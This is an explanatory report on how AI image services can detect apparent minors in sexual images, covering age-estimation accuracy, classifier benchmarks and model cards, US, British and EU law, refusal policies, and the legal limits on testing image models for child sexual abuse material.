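1. A detector finds each face in the picture.
2. The software crops the face, scales it to a standard size and usually turns it so that the eyes are level.
3. A neural network converts the crop into a list of numbers that capture features such as proportions and skin texture. It has learned which features matter from photographs of people whose ages someone recorded.
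4. The last part of the network turns those numbers into an age. Some networks produce a single figure, such as 21.4. Others produce a probability for each age, and the software takes the likeliest age or the average.

Averaging the ages a network considers possible can hide a substantial chance that the person is a minor. Suppose the network gives a 30% chance that someone is 15 and a 70% chance that they are 20. The average is 18.5, so the software would treat the person as an adult. A developer who wants to avoid missing minors would do better to use the probability that the person is under 18.

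The recorded ages also cause a problem for generated pictures. If a real 17-year-old looks 22, an estimate of 22 is wrong about their actual age but right about their apparent age. A generated person has only an apparent age, so the best available standard is how old a group of viewers would say the person looks.

Creţu and colleagues tested six tools that estimate age from a face, including the commercial service Amazon Rekognition and FairFace, which was designed to be about equally accurate across races. None can estimate an age if the face is hidden or outside the frame.

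### Bodies, questions and captions

Some estimators use the body as well as the face. MiVOLO, the one in Creţu's benchmark, finds the faces and bodies in a picture and predicts an age for each person. Using the body helps when a face is small or turned away. But a generated person's face and body may suggest different ages, and an estimator that blends the two could predict an age between them.

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and produces a written answer. The researchers used LLaVA, an open model, and asked whether the picture contained a child, both with and without a definition of "child". Such a model can use the whole picture, including clothes and surroundings, but a yes or no answer does not show whether the person looks like a toddler or a 17-year-old.

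Software can also use captions, most simply by searching them for words on a list. The researchers made three lists, the longest with 556 entries, including misspellings and phrases that state an age. Matching these entries even inside longer words detects more children than matching only whole words, but it also produces false matches, such as "brat" in "celebration". An alternative is to use a language model to classify whether a caption describes a child.

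A generated picture has no caption, only the user's request, which the image model may not have followed.

A developer can combine two detectors by flagging a picture if either one flags it. The combination finds every picture of a child that either detector would have found alone, but it also produces the false alarms of both.

### How large the errors are

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of software that estimates age from faces. It first published results in 2014 and now updates them as companies submit new software. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) describes the tests as independent and the photographs as withheld from developers, who therefore cannot tune their software to them.

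According to Regula, which sells identity-checking software, NIST sets two tasks. In the first, the software estimates an age from a photograph of one face. In the second, it decides whether the person is above a legal age limit, and NIST counts the minors it would pass and the adults it would wrongly stop.

The accuracy of age estimates is usually measured by mean absolute error, the average number of years by which they miss in either direction. In October 2024, software from the French company Idemia had the lowest error, at about 2.76 years on application photographs and 2.75 on border-crossing photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Results vary a good deal between products. When NIST released a study of six algorithms earlier that year, Kayee Hanaoka, who co-wrote it, saw "room for improvement across the board".

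Each of those figures is an average of 26 others, one for each sex at each of 13 ages. Software could therefore score well overall while misjudging teenage girls more often than other people. That would be a serious fault in a CSAM detector, because most of the AI-generated material the IWF finds depicts girls. However, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, Biometric Update's article on NIST's May 2026 update, reports that average errors and differences between demographic groups are both falling among the newest algorithms.

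NIST's photographs are also easier to judge than most of the images a service has to check. People applying for a visa or crossing a border usually face the camera in reasonable light, with nothing covering the face. NIST's figures are therefore best read as a measure of how well good software performs in favourable conditions.

### From an age to a yes or no

The simplest rule is to flag a picture if anyone in it has an estimated age under 18. Creţu and colleagues applied this rule to their age estimators by taking the lowest estimated age in each picture. False alarms become more likely as the number of people in a picture grows. If the software wrongly flags 5% of adult faces, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of pictures that show ten adults.

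Errors matter most near 18 because a small one is enough to change the answer. Suppose the estimates are correct on average and scatter around the true age in a bell curve, with a mean absolute error of 2.8 years. The standard deviation is then about 3.5 years, and the chance of flagging a person of age a with a cut-off of c is Φ((c − a) / 3.5), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula gives these results for two cut-offs:

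| True age | Chance of a flag with a cut-off of 18 | Chance of a flag with a cut-off of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 17 | 61% | 99% |
| 19 | 39% | 96% |
| 21 | 20% | 87% |
| 25 | 2% | 50% |
| 30 | under 0.1% | 8% |

With a cut-off of 18, software of this quality would miss nearly four in ten 17-year-olds. A cut-off of 25 would catch almost all of them, but it would also flag nearly everyone aged 19 and half of those aged 25.

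NIST tests the higher cut-off under the name "Challenge 25", after a British shop rule that anyone who looks under 25 must prove they are 18. A false positive in this test is a minor whom the software accepts as old enough, the opposite of a false alarm in child detection. Biometric Update reports that the lowest false positive rate in the May 2026 results was 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 percentage point, for software from the German company Dermalog. That is close to the table's estimate of 1% for 17-year-olds.

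### More than 20 detectors compared

Creţu and colleagues tested their detectors on ordinary pictures from the web, which are harder to classify than border photographs. They took samples from the two datasets they later used to train image models with and without pictures of children. People had labelled each sampled picture as showing a child or not.

For CC3M, the researchers used an existing random sample of 10,000 pictures containing people. For LAION-Face, two of the researchers labelled 2,000 pictures themselves, because labelling is expensive. For each type of detector, the table shows the one with the highest detection rate.

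| | CC3M sample | LAION-Face sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a child | 1,675 | 237 |
| Pictures without a child | 8,262 | 1,748 |
| Caption only: detection rate | 58.8% | 67.5% |
| Caption only: false-alarm rate | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Picture only: detection rate | 87.9% | 86.1% |
| Picture only: false-alarm rate | 10.9% | 7.1% |
| Picture and caption: detection rate | 93.9% | 92.4% |
| Picture and caption: false-alarm rate | 35.0% | 13.3% |

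Among the detectors that used only the picture, LLaVA did best on CC3M and Amazon Rekognition did best on LAION-Face. A likely reason is that Rekognition estimates age from faces. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a detectable face, while CC3M includes people seen from behind or only in part.

Adding captions raised the detection rate by about six percentage points in both samples, but it also produced more false alarms. These nearly doubled on LAION-Face, where a language model processed the captions, and more than tripled on CC3M, because the best combination there used the longest word list and accepted any matching run of letters.

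Judging by the LAION-Face figures, the two kinds of evidence also tend to miss children in the same pictures. If Rekognition and the language model had missed children independently, together they would have caught 95.5% of them, or 1 − (0.139 × 0.325), but they caught 92.4%. Their false alarms overlapped very little, so the combination kept almost all the false alarms from both.

Speed is another limitation. The best method for LAION-Face took 7.5 seconds per picture, and the language model spent nearly all of that time on the caption. The best method for CC3M took 0.17 seconds but needed a powerful graphics processor. The researchers calculate that labelling about two billion pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years. A service that checks pictures as it makes them has fewer to process, but its customers would notice a delay of several seconds.

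These rates are reported more precisely than the data justify. The LAION-Face sample contained only 237 pictures of children, so from sampling error alone, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 96%. The researchers also left out 78 pictures on which the labellers disagreed (63 from CC3M and 15 from LAION-Face). These few pictures probably included many of the people who looked close to 18, so the benchmark omits some of the cases that matter most to a service that permits adult content.

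Other tests have given quite different results. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kireev and colleagues in which the better of two commercial systems detected only 75.3% of children. Caetano and colleagues reported 99.0% for a vision-language model, but Creţu's team thinks that figure may be too high because the test excluded drawings and paintings and used only pictures of children whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family". A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the test pictures.

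### A million pictures

False alarms become a much larger problem when the target is rare. The best LAION-Face detector has a detection rate of 92.4% and a false-alarm rate of 13.3%. In a million pictures, of which one in 1,000 shows someone who looks under 18, it would correctly flag about 924 and wrongly flag about 132,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows an apparent minor | 924 | 76 | 1,000 |
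| Does not | about 132,900 | about 866,100 | 999,000 |

Only about one flag in 145 is correct, or 0.7%. In the benchmark, 48.5% of the same detector's flags were correct. The detector is no worse in the example, but children appeared in 12% of the benchmark pictures and appear in only 0.1% of these. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

(s × d) / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of pictures that show an apparent minor, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With s at 0.001 and d at 92.4%, f would have to fall to about 0.09% before even half the flags were correct. That is around 140 times lower than the rate in the benchmark.

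By the same arithmetic, Rekognition alone would detect 861 of the 1,000 apparent minors and wrongly flag about 70,900 pictures. Adding the language model would detect 63 more minors but wrongly flag about 62,000 more pictures, or nearly 1,000 for each additional minor.

The rates in this example come from ordinary web pictures, mostly of clothed people, and a detector could do better or worse on sexual or generated images. The share of one in 1,000 is invented. But the difficulty is real, as Amazon found when it had to retract more than a million mistaken reports from its scans for known CSAM.

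### Looking for abuse material directly

A CSAM classifier can score how likely a picture is to be CSAM without estimating the person's age. Developers train it on images that experts have already judged, which suits the task because the classifier learns from the kind of image it has to find. However, people cannot tell from the score alone whether a mistake concerned the person's age or the sexual nature of the picture.

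In July 2026, Thorn (2026) added separate optional labels for nudity, sexual content and "apparent maturity level" to Safer, its detection software for online platforms. The labels follow a classification scheme from INHOPE, an international network of hotlines. For a generated person, a maturity level is less misleading than an age in years. The labels help reviewers decide which pictures to look at first among those Safer has already flagged.

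Outsiders have had almost no way to compare such tools. In April 2026, François, Mitchell and colleagues complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that developers published little standard information about how the tools worked or where they failed. In their experience, organisations often gave up on child-safety tools because they could not evaluate them. François and colleagues asked for model cards, which are short documents, routine elsewhere in AI, that set out a model's purpose, performance and limits.

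Seven months later, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new CSAM image classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call it the first of its kind in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The card describes the classifier's design, categories, data and intended uses. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with NCMEC. Three of the article's five writers had also signed the April appeal, so it is unsurprising that they welcome the card's publication, but they are frank about its contents.

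The most troubling result comes from the test on labelled images, where the main signal detected about 61.3% of the CSAM in which the child was tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Abuse of a Black child was therefore roughly two and a half to four times as likely to be missed. Rodriguez and colleagues note that this finding depends on the test images resembling real cases, and that US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look, which makes the cause harder to find.

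Other companies' classifiers may have the same fault or a worse one, but outsiders cannot tell because those companies do not publish model cards. OpenAI also relies on data from other organisations, so it may not be able to correct the disparity alone. The card's stated limits include the field's lack of common standards and the difficulty of working with such sensitive material.

OpenAI also tried the classifier on pictures that its users had uploaded. It estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI's claim that images flagged by the new tool were about twice as likely to contain abuse follows from that estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each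 flag 1.9 times as likely to be right. This would mean much less work for reviewers, but the test does not establish how many abusive images both tools missed.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure:

- Reviewers at fal, which hosts generative models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as CSAM that was not on any list. That leaves 28% unconfirmed even among the flags with the highest scores.
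- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. A company may ban someone for content that is not CSAM, or decline to ban someone after a false alarm, so this is only a loose guide to accuracy.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualised children. Newsroom America gives no false-alarm rate to go with it.

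OpenAI's classifier has a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated, which could help investigators prioritise cases. It produces risk scores for people to review, as Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes, and does not determine whether an image is illegal. OpenAI offers it free to approved organisations. These organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

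### Generated faces

Estimators seem somewhat less accurate on generated faces than on photographs, but the evidence is limited. The main difficulty is deciding which age to count as correct. Researchers can use the age requested in the prompt, but if the image model draws a 15-year-old when asked for a 25-year-old, this method counts an accurate estimate of 15 as an error.

*Learning from Longitudinal Face Demonstration* (2017) compared an age estimator's error on real and synthetic faces. The synthetic faces came from an older kind of generator, which altered a photograph of a person to show them at another age for which a real photograph was also available. The estimator, trained only on real faces, was wrong by an average of 3.10 years on the real photographs and 3.94 to 4.27 years on the synthetic ones, depending on the generator, an increase of 27 to 38%. Some of that increase must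 come from generators that missed the intended age, and none of them worked like today's image models.

*Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (2025) compared portraits generated by recent image models with real photographs and concluded that the models keep a person's identity consistent but depict specific ages less accurately than real photographs do.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of bias in eight image models, reports a more reassuring result. The researchers used FairFace to judge the ages of the generated faces, and checked it on 100 pictures for each combination of sex, race and age group. They report an average accuracy of 73% for age, compared with 97% for sex and 90% for race, and describe the age result as consistent with their tests on synthetic faces. But sorting faces into broad age groups does not show how often the software confuses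 someone who looks 17 with someone who looks 19. The test may also have been fairly easy, since a model prompted for an old person may exaggerate the wrinkles and grey hair.

Creţu and colleagues avoided the problem by using human raters, but human rating is too slow for a service that has to check each picture before delivering it.

Companies check generated images automatically but publish little about age. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes software that screens each request and a model that examines every finished image before the user sees it. In a test with requests designed to break the rules, the two layers together caught 96.1% of prohibited images in the standard mode and 87.5% in a mode that reasons before drawing. The image check alone caught 87.3% and 76.9%. An automated grader labelled which images were prohibited, so these rates depend partly on its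 accuracy. They also cover every kind of prohibited image, including violence. OpenAI says it ran separate evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but the card gives no results.

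## What should a system do with a sexual image of someone whose age is unclear?

A system should refuse a request for a sexual image if an ordinary viewer could reasonably think the person is under 18, even if the request gives an older age. A generated person has no date of birth, so the system can judge age only from appearance and context. It should not treat every such refusal as evidence of a crime, because many of these images would show people who merely look young.

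### Unsuitable or abusive

A generated nude of a woman who is plainly about 40 is lawful in most of Europe and the United States. A service for artists might allow it while a homework app might refuse it, and either company could change its policy. If the figure looks 14, the picture is abusive whatever the company permits. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* therefore tells every developer who uses its services never to sexualise anyone under 18.

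A provider should therefore run two separate checks, one for sexual content and one for anyone who looks like a minor. The operator may decide how to handle the result of the sexual content check, but enabling adult content should not affect the check for minors.

### American law

In 1996, the U.S. Congress extended the definition of child pornography to any picture that "is, or appears to be," of a minor, and to material promoted as showing one. The Supreme Court's *Ashcroft, Attorney General, et al. v. Free Speech Coalition et al* (2002) struck down both provisions. The provisions covered films with young-looking adult actors as well as computer images, even if the work was not obscene. The Court observed that sexual pictures of people who appear to be 17 do not always offend community standards, and that artists have portrayed teenage sexuality for centuries.

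Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that the law could not cover images of young-looking adults, but she would have let it cover computer images that viewers could hardly tell from pictures of real children. Congress adopted nearly the same line in 2003. The U.S. Code now covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, though for these images it covers a narrower range of sexual conduct. A separate rule covers images of "identifiable" minors. Prosecutors must show that the person is recognisable, for example by a face or a birthmark, but need not prove who it is. This rule also protects adults if someone made the image from a picture of them as a child.

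Congress also wrote a narrower offence of offering or requesting material as child pornography, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *United States v. Williams* (2008). How someone describes a picture can therefore matter in law, as well as what it shows.

Drawings fall outside the "indistinguishable" test, but Congress banned obscene ones under a separate statute. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a man convicted over anime images argued that they showed no real child. The Eighth Circuit answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the child is real or fictional. His lawyers' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case and described the picture as a hand-drawn cartoon that did not show a "real looking person".

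The law on realistic generated images is less settled than the 2003 wording suggests. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Judge Lee, 2026) that the government could not prosecute a man for possessing obscene generated images of invented children in his own home. He still faces charges of producing and distributing such images and of sending them to a minor. The court had misgivings but considered itself bound by two Supreme Court rulings, *Ashcroft* and a 1969 decision on private possession of obscenity.

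In the full opinion, LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court reads *Ashcroft* as barring the government from criminalising images that involve no actual child and are not obscene. On that reading, the "indistinguishable" definition may cover more than the Constitution allows, although the court did not rule on it. Lee and one colleague also asked the Supreme Court for guidance, noting that Justice Clarence Thomas had foreseen in 2002 that technology might one day stop prosecutors from proving that a child was real.

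The ruling protects possession at home, so it offers little protection to an image service, which makes pictures and sends them to other people. Providers also have no constitutional duty to generate what a customer asks for.

### British and European law

Under Britain's *Protection of Children Act 1978*, an image that appears to be a photograph counts as showing a child if that is the impression it conveys. This applies even when some of the physical characteristics are an adult's, provided the "predominant impression" is of a child. A user therefore can't make a picture lawful by pointing to one adult feature or by writing an adult's age in the request.

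Which offence applies depends on how realistic the picture looks. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to ask whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. If not, they use the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, whose chapter on *Images of children* covers drawings and other non-photographic images. That offence has a higher threshold, because the picture must be pornographic and either grossly offensive or otherwise obscene. It uses the same test of impression for age. The College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* describes the difficulty this caused in the case of Hugh Nelson, whose computer-made images looked too much like cartoons to pass as photographs.

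As generators improve, more pictures will cross that line. According to OpenAI's 2026 system card *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the new model's greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing without safeguards.

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers sexual depictions of anyone "appearing to be a child", as well as realistic images of children who do not exist. Member states may make an exception if the person depicted was 18 or over at the time. They may also exempt realistic images that someone makes and keeps solely for private use, provided that no real abuse material was used to make them and there is no risk of their spreading. This second exception resembles the result in *Anderegg*, but it is optional. Rules on drawings are less uniform, and Creţu and colleagues note that both the legal status of fictional depictions and the penalties vary around the world.

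The exception for people who were really adults cannot apply to an invented person. In Britain, verifying customers' ages would only partly solve the problem for a service that let adults make sexual pictures of themselves. The test is whether the generated picture looks like a photograph and conveys the impression of a child, and the subject's real age does not change that. The service would have to check the pictures it generates as well as the customer's identity.

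### Why experts disagree about bodies

Courts disagree on whether experts can help determine age. In *R v Michael Land* (LCCSA, 1997), the English Court of Appeal held that a paediatrician's evidence about age was inadmissible because jurors could judge for themselves. American prosecutors have taken more interest in such evidence. *Child Protection, Exploitation, and Obscenity* (Vernia, Szuchman and colleagues) includes an article on how to use medical experts effectively.

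The English approach works well for small children, because anyone can tell they are children. Jurors may struggle when the person is close to 18, but a doctor looking at the same picture probably would not do much better.

Some expert witnesses have inferred the age of a person in a picture from their stage on the Tanner scale, which divides bodily development during puberty into five stages. James Tanner, the British paediatrician the scale is named after, and the American paediatrician Arlan Rosenbloom rejected this practice in a 1998 letter to the journal *Pediatrics*. They pointed out that no equation converts a stage into an age. Staging is also somewhat unreliable in itself, and doing it from photographs instead of a clinical examination adds an error of unknown size.

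The Tanner scale is least useful around age 18, where the legal distinction matters most. Healthy children reach the same stage at ages several years apart, and many reach the last stage by about 15 or 16, so the scale cannot distinguish a 16-year-old who has reached it from a 26-year-old. Some adults never show every feature of the last stage, so an expert might place them among adolescents. Tanner's best-known figures came from white British children in a children's home, and the timing of puberty differs between populations, so an expert who applies those figures to everyone will misjudge some groups more than others.

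Generated bodies add a further problem because they did not develop through growth. A model can combine features that rarely occur together in one person, so two experts who rely on different features may estimate different ages, with no birth record to check their estimates against.

Filtering pictures of children out of the training data could make such cases more common, because Creţu and colleagues' filtered models drew children who looked about 15 on average. Nobody has tested how this affects checks on finished pictures, but it probably makes them less reliable. A developer who filters the data should therefore test these checks on older teenagers in particular, using lawful, non-sexual pictures. Filtering may still reduce the number of abusive images overall, but the two safeguards are not independent, so a developer can't estimate their combined effect by multiplying their separate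 success rates.

### Refusing anyone who looks under 25

A service can refuse any sexual image of a person whose estimated age is below a cautious limit, such as 25. This blocks nearly all sexual images of older teenagers, but also most of those showing people in their early twenties.

When a service refuses to generate a sexual image of an invented person whose age is unclear, the refusal affects users who wanted a lawful picture, particularly adults who want to see people like themselves. Small adults and those with conditions that affect growth may find that the service will never depict anyone who resembles them. But no young-looking adult loses a job or an account, because the person depicted isn't real. The same rule would be much harsher on a website that hosts real performers, because it could cost adults their income. Such a site can rely on performers' identity documents instead.

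The rule also treats groups unequally if the software does. Suppose again that estimates scatter around the true age with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, and that the software misjudges one group by three years on average. With a limit of 25, the formula used earlier for age estimates gives these results:

| Average error for the group | 17-year-olds wrongly passed | 28-year-olds wrongly refused |
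|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% |
| Three years too old | 8% | 4% |
| Three years too young | 0.1% | 50% |

Adults lose access to lawful pictures if the software underestimates ages in their group. If it overestimates them, the group's adults face fewer refusals, but its children get the weakest protection. A provider should therefore measure errors separately for each group and set the age limit according to the group whose minors the software most often mistakes for adults. Everyone else would face more refusals, which seems fair in order to protect all children equally.

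### Reading the request as well

The wording of a request can help when the picture is ambiguous. If a user asks for a schoolchild and the model draws someone who might be 19, the request is good evidence of what the picture represents. In a letter published by US Senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI described a classifier that uses both text and images to predict whether someone under 18 appears or the caption mentions a minor.

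A reference to childhood can justify refusing a borderline image, but a stated age of 25 should never justify allowing a sexual image of a figure who looks 15. Otherwise, the people the safeguard is meant to stop could bypass it by lying.

Even a one-way rule makes mistakes. Adults call each other "girls" and "boys", university students are mostly adults, and a word that is neutral in one dialect may suggest a child in another. People who ordinarily use words the software misreads will be refused more often. The rule also doesn't help when the request doesn't mention age, so the image check has to be good enough to work alone.

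### Sending cases to people

Human reviewers can notice things that software misses, such as a joke in the request or a figure that is obviously a statue, but they are less useful for judging age. Suppose each reviewer is right 70% of the time about whether a borderline figure looks under 18. If three reviewers made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 78% of the time. But all three see the same misleading face, so they will tend to make the same mistake, and the gain will be smaller.

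Human review also puts reviewers at a risk that the other rules avoid. Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to CSAM can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Users lose some privacy, because staff would look at lawful sexual pictures that adults had made for themselves. Human review is also too slow to cover every picture.

For those reasons, companies tend to use human reviewers as a second check. OpenAI writes in its account of how it combats child exploitation that its experts review material only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. This limits what staff have to see, but they never see the images the classifier misses. A borderline image should stay blocked until someone reviews it, since delaying a lawful image by a day does less harm than letting a user copy an abusive one.

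### Refusing all sexual images

A system that refuses all sexual images doesn't have to estimate anyone's age, so a mistaken estimate can't let an abusive image through. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes a policy that applies earlier, excluding sexual content from the training data whether it involves minors or adults.

A ban on all sexual images denies lawful images to every adult who wants them, including people who want pictures only of the unmistakably middle-aged. But it does not single out adults who look young, and errors in estimating a group's age cannot cause its members to be excluded more often than others. The definition of "sexual" could still introduce some unfairness, for example if the software flags some bodies more readily than others in the same swimsuit.

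A service that can't measure its errors in estimating age, or has no particular reason to offer adult content, should choose a ban. Any other service could combine a cautious age limit with a one-way check of the request, and reserve human review for appeals and serious cases.

### Refusing without accusing

Even a service that bans all sexual images has to consider age when it decides what to do about the person who asked for one. Refusing the request does little harm to an innocent user, closing their account does more, and reporting them to the authorities could lead to a police investigation. Each step therefore needs stronger evidence than the last. An age limit of 25 is sensible for refusals, but using it for reports would accuse large numbers of people who had asked for a picture of a 23-year-old and flood hotlines with false alarms like those Amazon later had to retract.

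American law requires companies to report apparent CSAM, so a provider may not ignore a sexual picture of someone who looks like a child. Trained staff should review these pictures along with the request and any pattern of similar requests. If the person could just as easily be an adult and nothing in the request suggests otherwise, the provider should withhold the picture and tell the user that it does not make sexual images of people who may look under 18.

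## How can these claims be tested when making the images is a crime?

Researchers mostly have to test these claims indirectly. In most countries, it is illegal for them to possess CSAM, train a model on it or generate it, even to test a safeguard. Experiments with harmless stand-ins support the claim that image models can combine separately learned concepts, but they can't establish how often a model would produce CSAM. An April 2026 British law allows ministers to authorise direct tests, but it doesn't protect testers until ministers use that power.

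### Who may do what

Kale and colleagues set out what four groups may do, mainly with American law in mind:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold or view CSAM | No | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on CSAM | No | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

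There are a few exceptions for developers. A company that finds CSAM on its own platform may sometimes be allowed to convert the images into lists of numbers and train a detector on those. To access CSAM directly, it would need to partner with the police or a hotline. A hotline can give a partner limited, secure access for building detection tools, but only the police can test whether an image generator produces CSAM. Kale and colleagues warn that the police may lack the money or technical skill to do so.

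A laboratory that wants to stop its model from writing malicious software can lawfully create examples of such software and train on them, as the leading laboratories do. It cannot lawfully do the same with CSAM, because creating the images is a crime even when the purpose is to stop a model from producing them.

According to Kale and colleagues, developers either test with stand-in concepts or avoid such testing entirely. Avoiding it is legally safer, but a company that does so relies on safeguards whose failure rate it doesn't know.

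The restrictions also hold back research that has little to do with the composition problem. For example, some researchers are developing ways to alter a photograph invisibly so that "nudify" software can't edit it. To check that this protects children's pictures, someone would have to try to nudify one. Kale and colleagues still call the restrictions ethical and necessary, and want testing methods that respect them.

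### What makes a good stand-in

A stand-in is good evidence if it is about as hard for a model to produce as the real combination. That depends on how often each concept appears in the training data, how the concepts affect each other in a picture, and how easily people can recognise the result. The unfiltered model must also be able to produce the stand-in, because otherwise a filtered model's failure to produce it would not show that the filter worked. Creţu and colleagues point out that a more complex stand-in might require a larger training set for this reason.

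Glasses differ from the real case on all three counts, and the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction.

How often a concept appears in the training data can greatly change the result. In Kale and colleagues' hair-and-glasses test, raising the number of glasses pictures from 750 to 1,000 increased the success rate about fifteenfold. A model trained on unfiltered LAION-5B could have far more examples of adult content than Kale's model had of glasses, so in this respect the small experiment probably understates the risk.

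The filtering experiment has a different weakness. Creţu's team tried to filter out all pictures of children, but the filter missed thousands. If some of those children wore glasses, the model had seen a few examples of the combination it was later asked to generate. The experiment would then understate how well filtering works when the combination is absent from the data.

Glasses are probably easier to combine with childhood than sexual content is, because glasses cover a small part of the face and are worn by people of all ages, whereas sexual content involves the whole body and its lawful examples show only adults. If so, the experiments overstate the risk.

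Creţu and colleagues also note that their pictures always include a face and often show no body, and that they did not test poses. Some CSAM leaves out the face so that nobody can identify the child. Faceless pictures might be easier for a model to generate, since they require less knowledge of what children look like, or harder, since the body has to be accurate, so the direction of this bias is unclear.

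**How easily people recognise the result.** Creţu's raters did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses, even though almost anyone can recognise glasses. The study counted a picture as a success if a rater was even slightly confident. An offender who wanted a realistic picture of a much younger child would reject some of those successes, so the count may overstate how useful the model would be to them. Raters of the real case would also have to judge whether a picture was sexually explicit, which is more ambiguous than whether someone is wearing glasses.

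Offenders may also put in more effort than researchers do. Kale and colleagues warn that the requests researchers invent may not resemble those of real offenders. Creţu and colleagues add that offenders cooperate, may have powerful computers and may be willing to wait days for a result, since they might consider this less risky than obtaining existing abuse images. Experiments with a limited set of requests could therefore understate the risk.

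There is no way to calculate whether these biases cancel out, so the 12 attempts that Creţu's team needed with CC3M should not be quoted as an estimate for CSAM. The experiment does show that a model can still combine a concept with another after most pictures of it have been removed from the training data. If glasses are the easier combination, a filter that fails to block them might still block CSAM, and a filter that does block them would be more reassuring.

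A closer stand-in would be an activity that involves the whole body and that almost only adults are photographed doing, such as performing surgery. If filtered models could draw child surgeons as readily as children in glasses, the objection that glasses are too easy a test would be weaker. Similar results from several very different stand-ins would be more informative than a more precise figure for one.

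### Testing the two concepts separately

A developer can also test whether a model has learned each concept on its own. One test would ask for non-sexual pictures of children. A separate test, where the law permits it, would ask for sexual pictures of people who are unmistakably middle-aged. A model that can't produce one or the other is unlikely to produce the combination unless someone trains it further. These tests would also be a rough check on a company's claim that it kept adult content and pictures of children apart in its training data.

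The test of adult content carries some legal risk, because a model asked for an older adult may draw someone who looks much younger. American providers must report apparent CSAM, so they would need a procedure for handling such an image before testing.

A model that passes both tests has learned both concepts, but the tests don't measure how often it can combine them. For example, the CelebA model trained without smiling men had learned about both smiles and men, but it produced smiling men in only about 2.5% of attempts. Multiplying the success rates from the two tests would therefore be misleading.

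### Auditing a model without making pictures

Kale and colleagues suggest two broad approaches that might detect the ability from inside the model. One examines a picture's internal representation partway through generation, before a visible image exists. The other is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what individual parts of a trained network do. If researchers could identify the parts that combine adult content with childhood, they might be able to measure or weaken them without generating an illegal image.

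Neither approach is ready to certify a model. According to Kale and colleagues, nobody has explored mechanistic interpretability as a way to audit models for CSAM. The closest result may be the AI Security Institute's test on add-ons trained on synthetic faces, which detected from the weights whether an add-on depicted children. The test covered only age, and its developers could check the results because the faces were harmless.

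Checking an audit's scores is much harder for CSAM. To trust them, researchers have to know that models with high scores can produce the material and that models with low scores can't. They can't lawfully test this by generating it, and Kale and colleagues warn that even seeking out models trained on CSAM may expose researchers to risk. An audit could use stand-ins instead, but it would then have the same weaknesses they do.

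Stopping generation before the image is finished may not remove the legal problem either. The U.S. Code's definition of a visual depiction includes stored data that can be converted into an image, so a tester would need to know whether data from an unfinished image qualified.

### Britain's plan for authorised testers

The UK has chosen to change the law so that some people can test for CSAM directly. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies could not tell when their safeguards failed because testing was either illegal or carried significant legal risk. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the case made for the change in the House of Lords, which was that testers could be prosecuted for creating illegal images in their work.

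The government's first version would only have let ministers authorise tests to investigate "child sexual abuse image-generators", meaning tools made or adapted to produce abuse images. In November 2025 the government replaced it with a power that extends to ordinary models, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), an announcement from the British campaign group CARE, describes the intended testers as technology companies and child-protection charities.

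The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, and the testing power came into force on 29 June. It does not itself authorise anyone. Three further steps are necessary:

1. Ministers must write regulations that create the defence.
2. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft.
3. The Secretary of State must authorise the particular tester.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets no deadline for these three steps. Until all of them are complete, the new power does not protect a company that generates an illegal image as a test.

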